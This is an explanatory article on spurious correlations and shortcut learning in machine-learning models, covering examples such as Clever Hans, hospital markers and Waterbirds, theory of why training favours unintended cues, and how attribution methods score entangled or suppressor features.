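# Spurious correlations in training data: how models come to rely on unintended cues, and how well explanations reveal them

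## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In the most common set-up, each training example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, such as "sick" or "healthy", and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which property of the X-ray the model should use. If the sick patients' scans also share a visible property that isn't a sign of the disease, the model can match the labels using that property, and it will keep being right as long as the property and the disease occur together. Researchers call such an association a spurious correlation. Much of the research on the subject examines when models depend on one and whether the tools people use to explain a model's outputs would reveal it.

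### The horse that could not count

The standard illustration is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. That September, a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out fraud.

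In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the tests that showed how the horse Hans got his answers. When Pfungst held up number cards, Hans got 98% right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present knew it. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders, and Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to tiny head movements. People who had just posed a problem leaned forward a little to watch his hoof, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which stopped him. They did this without realizing it. Finally, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and got 14.

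The earlier demonstrations were real tests in a way, because they used new questions and many new questioners. But nearly every questioner knew the answer, so the head movement was almost always present, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not have exposed it.

A *cue* is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. The *intended feature* is the property the designers want the model to use (for Hans, the sum), and an *unintended cue* is one they did not want it to use (the head movement). Features are *entangled* when they vary together in the data, so that the data alone cannot fully separate their contributions to the label. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but should not be expected to hold everywhere the model is used. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that uses an unintended cue. A model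 that gives right answers by using a shortcut is a *Clever Hans predictor*.

These terms come from separate research communities. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) argue that the terms describe the same problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods from those communities.

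### Two hospitals

Suppose a developer pools chest X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A supplies X-rays of 400 sick patients and 100 healthy ones, and hospital B supplies 100 sick and 400 healthy. Each hospital puts its own marker in the corner of its films. A model that uses only the marker, and nothing from the lungs, can label every patient from A as sick and every patient from B as healthy. It will be right for 400 of the 500 patients at each hospital, an accuracy of 80%.

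The hospital here is a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the cue and the label and so links them. It determines which marker appears on the film, and its mix of patients affects how likely the label is to be "sick". The marker and the disease have no effect on each other.

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a random part of the dataset (say 200 scans) that they set aside before training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it misses the marker rule. A random fifth of the pool contains about 80 sick and 20 healthy patients from A, and 20 sick and 80 healthy from B, so the marker predicts the label as well as before and the model again scores about 80%. Another random split gives roughly the same score. The rule fails only when the proportions change. With 250 sick and 250 healthy patients from each hospital, the marker carries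 no information about the disease and the score falls to 50%, no better than chance.

Even on a toy problem, a network can be right for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have separated the original pictures, so testing on more pictures of that kind could not have shown which cue the network used.

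Held-out accuracy can also favour the wrong model outright. Suppose that in every group of patients half the scans are clear enough to diagnose perfectly, and the other half show nothing useful. Here is how three possible models would do:

| What the model uses | Random held-out split | Equal numbers of sick and healthy at each hospital | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 80% | 50% | 0% |
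| Lungs only, with a guess when the scan is unclear | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Lungs when the scan is clear, marker otherwise | 90% | 75% | 50% |

A developer who compares the models by held-out score will choose the one that uses both the lungs and the marker, and will rank the only model that ignores the marker last.

The final column is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any group of test cases that share both a cue and a label. Here there are four groups (sick at A, healthy at A, sick at B, healthy at B). The marker-only model is right about every sick patient at A and every healthy patient at B but wrong about everyone else, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Because each group is scored separately, failures in a small group show up even when the marker happens to work in a large one.

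Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this measure familiar with a dataset called Waterbirds. They placed photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, usually matching the background to the kind of bird. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 had a waterbird on land. A standard image network of the time reached 97.3% average accuracy on test pictures but 60.0% in its worst group. It scored 100% in every group on the training pictures, so checking accuracy by group on those pictures would not have revealed the problem. Presumably the network had enough capacity to fit the few exceptions individually.

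Comparing groups requires someone to already know about the cue and to have recorded it for each test case. A developer who never thought about hospital markers couldn't make the comparison. This is a major reason people turn to explanations.

### What makes a correlation spurious

People use "spurious" in different ways. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that the two quantities move together by coincidence or because something else drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are both driven by the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious in this sense, but it is stable, so one can still be used to predict the other.

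Machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal test. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers instead objected to correlations because they were irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, did harm, or were cues a human would not use.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes the complaint about generalising precise by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but once the model is in use, it carries no such information. The hospital marker fits this definition well. Among the unclear scans in the developer's pool, a patient with an A marker is four times as likely to be sick as healthy. In a population with equal numbers, a patient with the same marker and the same kind of scan is as likely to be sick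 as healthy. Bell and Wang see a difficulty with the general idea, however. No correlation survives every conceivable change of setting, so someone has to say which settings count.

Other correlations are stable but still unwanted. Bell and Wang note that abusive comments online mention minority groups unusually often, but a filter that relies on this will penalise innocent mentions of those groups. Whether a correlation is unwanted also depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the water behind a duck is spurious if the model should recognise the bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the model should classify by habitat.

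Instability is probably the most practical of these criteria for testing explanations, because researchers can measure the effects of changing the setting. Deciding which feature was intended still depends on what the designers wanted.

"Confounder" also has two meanings. Steinmann and colleagues observe that many machine-learning papers use it for the unintended cue itself. In that sense the confounder would be the marker, while in the causal sense it is the hospital.

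### How features become entangled

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three mechanisms that link a cue to a label. Most of the usual sources of spurious correlations fall under one of them.

Sometimes a cue predicts the label because the two share a cause, as with the two hospitals. Merged datasets are the classic example, because each source has its own mix of labels and its own file format, image borders or writing style. Similarly, if the sickest patients are scanned on a portable machine, the look of that machine's images will predict illness.

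Annotators can also introduce spurious cues when they write examples to fit a label. Crowd workers asked to write a sentence that contradicts a given one tend to use words like "never" and "nobody", so those words predict the label "contradiction" whatever the sentences are about.

Selection is the least obvious way for data to acquire a spurious correlation. If the editors of a bird archive prefer typical pictures, they might keep a photograph of a duck on a pond and discard one of a duck on a lawn. Nobody has altered the photographs, but because the decision to keep each one depended on both bird and background, the two are more closely linked in the archive than in the world.

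Grunenwald and colleagues built text datasets with each mechanism and then reversed the link between cue and label at test time. In all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, ordinary training did worse than a method designed to discard unstable cues, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. So whether a model picks up a cue does not seem to depend on how the cue got into the data.

Social patterns can enter by any of these routes, and they are the hardest to remove by collecting more data. In CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and a model trained to recognise hair colour tends to use gender as well. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish between correlations that a distorted sample introduces and correlations that exist in the world. Better sampling can remove the first kind, but even a perfectly representative sample of nurses would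 be mostly women.

### Reliance, and what explanations output

*Reliance* is how much a model's output changes when one changes a cue and holds everything else fixed. Pfungst measured it on Hans when he kept the question the same and moved his head at the wrong time. In the hospital example, one would replace the A marker with a B marker and leave the lungs alone. The marker-only model would change its answer on every scan, the lungs-only model on none, and the mixed model on the unclear half. (The last two *tie* at 75% when the hospitals have equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so even that test would not have told them apart.)

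The same test works on systems that do more than classify inputs. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to answer factual questions with web search and mathematics questions by running code. During training, the factual questions came with a pair of irrelevant formatting tags. When the researchers added those tags to a mathematics question, the agent called the search tool.

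The definition can be hard to satisfy. Swapping a marker leaves the lungs unchanged, but rewording a sentence to remove one word usually changes something else. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) acknowledge that their edits in *UNMASK* cannot hold every other property of a text fixed.

Explanations are the other way to find out what a model responds to. The main kinds differ a good deal in what they put in front of the user:

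- A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its importance to one prediction; drawn over an image, the scores form a *heatmap*.
- A *concept test* returns a measurement of how sensitive a prediction is to a human-named property, such as "striped", which it represents as a direction inside the network.
- *Training-data attribution* ranks the training examples by their influence on a given prediction.
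- A *counterfactual edit* is a changed copy of the input that differs from the original in one chosen feature, for comparison of the model's two outputs.
- An analysis of internal features picks out patterns of activity inside the network that a given input sets off, usually alongside other inputs that set off the same patterns.
- A language model can also write out its reasons for an answer in ordinary sentences.

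### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Three questions need separate answers: what the data contain, what the model uses, and what the explanation displays. A heatmap with a bright patch over the hospital marker doesn't by itself establish that the data contain a spurious correlation, that the model uses it, or that the heatmap reveals it.

The data can contain a cue that the model does not use. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten superficial cues in a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. They then edited each cue out and checked how the predictions of two older language models changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Neither model used one cue, an "always" or "every" in one sentence with a "never" or "no" in the other, even though the odds of the associated label were about ten times higher when it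 was present (an odds ratio of about 10). The marker in the two-hospital pool has an odds ratio of 16. This is a property of the pooled data and stays the same whatever model the developer trains.

Explanations can change while the model stays the same. Concept-based explanations need a set of example images with the concepts marked, and *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations (2022)* tried several such sets on one scene classifier. "Dog" came out as important for recognising a cornfield with one set but not with another. *Do not explain without context (2021)* examined plots of how a model's output varies with one feature, and found that a small change to the data behind the plot made a clear trend disappear.

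A feature can also get a high score without predicting anything itself. Suppose some X-rays are overexposed, which makes lungs look brighter than they are. A model could correct for this by subtracting the brightness of an empty corner of the film. The corner carries no information about disease, but it helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature, which makes it a *suppressor*. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization (2024)*, several popular attribution methods systematically give importance to suppressors. A radiologist who saw the corner highlighted might reasonably but wrongly suspect a shortcut, because the model does use the corner, but only to correct for exposure.

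Different users need different explanations of a model. *True to the Model or True to the Data? (2020)* recommends one way of calculating feature importance for applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction about them, and another for biologists who want to learn about the relationships underlying the data.

To check an explanation against the model, researchers need another way to know what the model uses. They can edit inputs, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, or add a *planted cue* to the training data, an artificial cue such as a coloured square on every image of one class.

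## Theory: why training settles on the unintended cue

In the two-hospital example, a model could use the lungs, the marker or both. A model small enough to solve by hand shows one reason training may favour the marker.

### Two inputs and one equation

Suppose the label y is either 1 or −1. The intended feature is x1 = y and the cue is x2 = 3y, so the cue carries the same information on a scale three times as large. A linear model outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training adjusts the weights w1 and w2 to minimize the average squared difference between output and label. The output equals (w1 + 3w2)·y, so it matches every label whenever w1 + 3w2 = 1.

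Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation. The pair (1, 0) uses only the intended feature and (0, 1/3) uses only the cue. Both have zero error on the training data and on any held-out data from the same source. Statisticians say the weights are not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of such data can determine them.

The training procedure therefore determines which solution the model reaches. Gradient descent, the standard method, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Every example here is a multiple of (1, 3), so every step changes w2 three times as much as w1. Starting from (0, 0), training ends at (0.1, 0.3). This is also the solution with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When y = 1, the intended feature contributes 0.1 to the output and the cue contributes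 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, or 90% of the total. If the cue reverses and the intended feature stays the same, the output drops from 1 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model gets the answer wrong.

The cue dominates only because of its scale. With x2 = y/3, the same procedure would end at (0.9, 0.3) and the cue would contribute 10%. The starting point also matters. On the original data, training from (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.7, 0.1), and this model still gives the right sign (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4) when the cue reverses. Both models trained on the original data score perfectly on it, so a developer could not tell them apart by their scores.

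*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual term for this situation, *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

### When the cue is sometimes wrong

Most real cues have exceptions. Suppose x2 = 3y for 90% of the examples and −3y for the other 10%. Now only (1, 0) gives zero error, so in principle even rare exceptions are enough to rule out relying on x2. Yet trained models still rely on cues with many exceptions.

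Models sometimes rely on the cue because the intended feature is noisy and the cue helps where that feature is unclear, as the marker did for unclear scans. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because models also rely on cues when the intended feature is perfectly predictive.

Another reason is *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that developers add to stop a model from fitting noise. In the example with 10% exceptions, adding a penalty of w1² + w2² to the average squared error moves the best weights from (1, 0) to about (0.30, 0.17). The cue now contributes 0.51 to the output and the intended feature 0.30, so the model is wrong on every exception. The penalty favours the cue because the cue's larger scale means that a small weight has a large effect on the output.

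Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse the same effect for linear models with many inputs and noisy labels. To measure reliance, they replace the intended feature with an unrelated one, for example by putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and check whether the output still varies with the original label. With no penalty and enough examples to determine the weights, the expected reliance is zero. But some penalty usually improves accuracy on new data. They prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the features, the penalty with the lowest test error falls in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. So a developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data will end up with a model that uses the cue.

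Bombari and Mondelli also identify one precise sense in which a cue can be easy. A model relies more on a cue that varies in only a few dominant directions, as a plain background does, than on one whose variation is spread over many. When they processed the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to even out that variation, the model relied on them less.

### Geometric and statistical skew

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models rely on an unintended cue even in easy tasks. They studied linear classifiers on problems where the intended feature always predicts the label, a simple boundary separates the classes, and the unintended cue takes only two values and mispredicts the label for some examples.

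Given enough time, gradient descent on such data approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. In the simplest case, where the intended feature and the cue each take two values, the data form four points, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the cue. It has to classify all four points correctly, and the number of examples at each point makes no difference. This was a puzzle because the four points seem to capture everything important about cows on grass and camels on sand.

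Unlike the four points, real examples vary in difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more images of digits they used, the larger the weights a classifier needed to separate them all by a fixed margin. They suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. The exceptions to a cue are few, so small weights on the intended feature are enough to separate them. The classifier can therefore keep its total weight smaller by using the cue for the majority and the intended feature only as much as the exceptions require. Nagarajan and colleagues call this *geometric skew*.

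Let r be the norm of the weights needed to separate the exceptions (examples whose cue disagrees with their label) by the intended feature alone, divided by the norm needed to separate all the examples that way. For a cue with values 1 and −1, the cue's weight provably lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. As exceptions become more common, r approaches 1 and the upper limit falls to zero.

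*Statistical skew* arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the four points again have both features on the same scale, and the cue agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The first step of gradient descent changes the cue's weight by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as much as the intended feature's weight. Later steps should undo the change to the cue's weight, but under the usual classification losses the steps shrink as the model becomes more confident. The cue's contribution to the output, relative to the intended feature's, falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

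To separate this effect from geometry, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with the cue agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. Even so, neural networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced one.

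They also proved that linear models do not rely on the cue in these easy tasks when both skews are absent. Their evidence for deep networks is experimental, and they expect other causes there too.

### Simple features first

Neural networks also tend to favor simple features, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when the decision boundary it needs has fewer straight pieces. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

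Researchers built datasets in which several features, some simpler than others, each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the simplest one. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Scrambling the photographs had no effect on the networks' outputs, while scrambling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

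Networks still relied on the simple feature when this lowered their accuracy on new data from the same source. Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy with several banded features that each allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored about 95% on test data, and scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. When the data lacked the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded ones and scored 100%.

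These datasets are artificial because nobody had a general definition of a "feature", so researchers built data in which the features were obvious, according to *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023). The paper rigorously defines simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and proves that such networks have it. Simplicity bias can also cause harm without a shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model trained on balanced data can do worse on one group just because that group's examples are more complex.

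*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a more detailed theory of how training comes to favor a simple cue. It studies inputs of many values, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as XOR. Neither value predicts the label by itself, so a network has to learn them in combination. The third value is the cue, which agrees with the label except in a small share λ of examples.

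At first, the network's weights on the cue and on the XOR pattern both grow exponentially, but the weights on the cue have a large head start because the cue helps predict the label by itself. Soon the network classifies nearly all the majority examples confidently. Those examples then contribute little to further updates, so the weights on the XOR pattern almost stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy approaches 100% where the cue agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees, even with about as much data as a network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

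The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the cue's weights grew and then shrank, and some neurons learned the XOR pattern after about 500 steps. The network ended with separate groups of neurons for the two features, and it never fully lost the cue.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of network training. Early in training, the network learns the cue faster than the intended feature if the cue's strength times 2α − 1 exceeds the intended feature's strength, where α is the fraction of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. For example, if the cue is three times as strong as the intended feature, the network learns the cue faster when the cue agrees with the label in more than two thirds of the examples.

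Such a lead does not always last, as the XOR simulations showed, and training settings affect it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that networks rely less on unintended cues when each training step is large. In experiments on coloured digits, a large update could erase a neuron's growing use of colour, presumably because the network had just misclassified some digits that broke the colour pattern. Two developers with the same dataset may therefore get models that rely on a cue to different degrees, which limits how much one can infer from the data alone.

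### Why a larger model can be worse

A model is *overparameterised* if it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. Overparameterisation usually improves average accuracy, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that it can lower accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

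In experiments with models of many sizes, extra capacity cancelled the benefit of *reweighting*, a common correction that makes examples from small groups count for more in the training error. On CelebA, where hair colour is the label and gender is the cue, the smallest reweighted network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 73.4% and the best large model 57.6%. Without reweighting, the worst group did badly at every model size.

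Their explanation is that large models tend to fit the data with as little memorising as possible. Suppose the cue is right for 950 of 1,000 training pictures, while the intended feature is too noisy to classify 200 of them. A model has to memorise 50 pictures if it uses the cue and 200 if it uses the intended feature, so a large model tends to use the cue. A small model can't memorise the 50 exceptions, so if they count heavily in the error, it has to find a rule that works for them.

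Sagawa and colleagues proved that training can settle on the unintended cue in linear models with extra noise inputs that allow memorising. When the cue is nearly noise-free and matches the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a sufficiently large model classifies at most a third of the worst group correctly. A model without the noise inputs can classify more than three quarters correctly there. Reweighting the examples doesn't help the large model because training approaches the same maximum-margin solution regardless of their weights.

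Discarding data worked better. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data, and a large network then reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group. When the groups are the same size, relying on the cue no longer reduces the number of examples the network has to memorise.

Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide model of a certain type, trained without a penalty on large weights, gives nearly the same outputs as a linear model trained with one. Extra width can therefore make a model rely on the cue through the same mechanism as regularisation.

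### Learned but underused

A network that gives wrong answers on the exceptions may have failed to learn the intended feature, or it may have learned the feature and given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds. They varied how often the background matched the kind of bird in training, then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the bird alone against plain grey:

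| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, bird on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the background was removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. Even the network that had never seen a mismatched picture in this training had usable information about the bird. But it had a head start, because Kirichenko and colleagues began with networks that already recognised the many kinds of object in ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

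Their correction, *deep feature reweighting*, follows from this result. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier that combines features computed by the earlier layers. They kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as one would expect when the background does help on most pictures. Retraining one layer did at least as well in the worst group as a method that used group labels throughout training, which reached 91.4%. On CelebA, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. On the sentence pairs where negation words predict "contradiction", it rose less, from 65.9% to 74.7%.

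Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, this time without earlier training on photographs. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new linear classifier could use the network's last features to tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. At 100%, this no longer worked well for cars and trucks, though it still did when the lower image was simpler, such as another digit or a piece of clothing. So the complete disregard for complex features that Shah and colleagues reported seems to depend on a cue with no exceptions. The loss of the information itself seems to depend also on a large gap in complexity between the cue and the other feature.

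The XOR results fit this pattern. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that deep feature reweighting assumes the network has learned both features. In their theorem, the training data contain almost no exceptions to the spurious correlation and the network barely learns the intended feature, so a new last layer has little to use. Their simulations with more exceptions support the assumption.

Retraining the last layer can also fall short because networks sometimes discard important attributes towards that layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. Last-layer retraining also needs a small dataset that is free of the spurious correlation, according to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient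 for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). Like worst-group accuracy, it therefore depends on someone already knowing the cue.

### Entanglement in the data and in the network

A network can learn features separately even when they always vary together in the training data. Networks trained on Waterbirds with no mismatched pictures could still classify the birds once the background was removed, although bird and background always varied together in that training set. Conversely, a network may mix up features that are independent in the data.

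*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this second kind of entanglement. It treats each feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity and defines a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it points the same way as another or exactly the opposite way. When the value is high, adjusting one feature inside the network will disturb another.

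Some overlap is unavoidable when a network has more features than dimensions. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences from three *Markov chains*, processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each chain supplied four features, so the network had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. The lowest average entanglement geometrically possible is √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43, but the measured average was around 0.8.

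They then made one chain scarce and gradually added its data back, training ten networks for each mixture. When the chain was scarcest, its features were more entangled than the others. Their entanglement fell sharply towards the average as their share of the data grew. Scarcity alone, without any spurious correlation, had made their directions less distinct.

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. When 4chan made up 25% of the training text, linear classifiers were about one percentage point better on average at detecting toxic text from the model's internal activity. This evidence is indirect because it shows that toxicity became easier to separate but does not measure its overlap with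 other features.

Including toxic training data had a clearer benefit when toxicity was suppressed by shifting the model's internal activity along the direction for it. On one test, scored from 0 to 100, a weak shift reduced the toxicity of a model trained only on clean text from 41.4 to 36.3. The same shift reduced the toxicity of a model trained with 10% toxic data from 49.5 to 16.3. The advantage shrank when the share of toxic data rose above 10%.

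This suggests that adding pictures of waterbirds on land could reduce a network's reliance on the background in two ways, by weakening the link between bird and background in the data and by giving the network a more distinct representation of the rare combination. Li and colleagues did not test the second effect on shortcuts, and the text they added did not consist of exceptions to a cue.

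## Theory: what an explanation can say when features are entangled

People use explanation methods to find out which rule a model learned, but each method calculates a different quantity, and entanglement affects these quantities differently.

### How the methods calculate their scores

Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x with features x1, x2 and so on. The simplest heatmap shows the *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly:

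score of feature i = ∂f/∂xi

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw *saliency maps* for image classifiers. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is its weight. In other models, the gradient can be zero even when the feature matters. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

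Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate *integrated gradients*. Their method starts from a *baseline* x′, such as a black image, changes it gradually into x, and averages the gradient along the way:

score of feature i = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

As the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. But any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a hospital marker would score zero however much the model relied on them.

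*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), starts from the output and works backwards. It divides each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Ri = Σj (zij / Σk zkj) × Rj

Here zij is the activity of neuron i times the weight of its connection to neuron j. If a neuron has a score of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1, the neurons that made those contributions get scores of 6 and 2. The scores in every layer therefore add up to the output, which *What is relevant in a text document?* calls the conservation principle. Many versions add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value close to zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images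 using explanation methods* used 1 in the final layer of its tissue classifiers, which would change the 6 and 2 to 4.8 and 1.6. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs on every input can get different scores, because the rule depends on each network's internal structure.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known:

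φi = ΣS [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

A model cannot run with features missing, so Shapley methods fill in the unknown ones. *Interventional* Shapley values fill them in from random cases in the data, whatever the known features are. *Conditional* Shapley values use only cases that match the known features. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

For concept tests, the standard method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects some images that show a concept, such as stripes, and some random images. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the activity a(x) that they produce in one layer of the network. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. The sensitivity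 of a class to the concept is the rate at which the class's score h rises as the activity moves in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Even a meaningless set of images produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

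Training-data attribution often uses *influence functions*, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to modern models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). It estimates, without retraining, what would happen if one training example z counted for slightly more or less. With the sign convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), the influence of z on a test case t is

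I(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the error that training minimizes. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means that removing z should make the model less confident in its prediction for t.

### A high score for a feature that predicts nothing

The clearest case of a misleading score involves a suppressor, such as the empty corner of an X-ray film when exposure varies. Let y be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let d be the exposure, which is equally likely to be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The brightness of the lungs is x1 = y + d and that of the corner is x2 = d. A model that uses only the lungs can be right at most 60% of the time, and one that uses only the corner 50%, which is chance. But x1 − x2 = y, so a model that subtracts the corner's brightness from that of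 the lungs is always right.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to examples of this kind in 2014. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that many methods give in a version with normally distributed noise. In the simpler version here, a sick patient with an exposure of 2 has x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, and the scores are:

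| Method | Lungs | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 3 | −2 |
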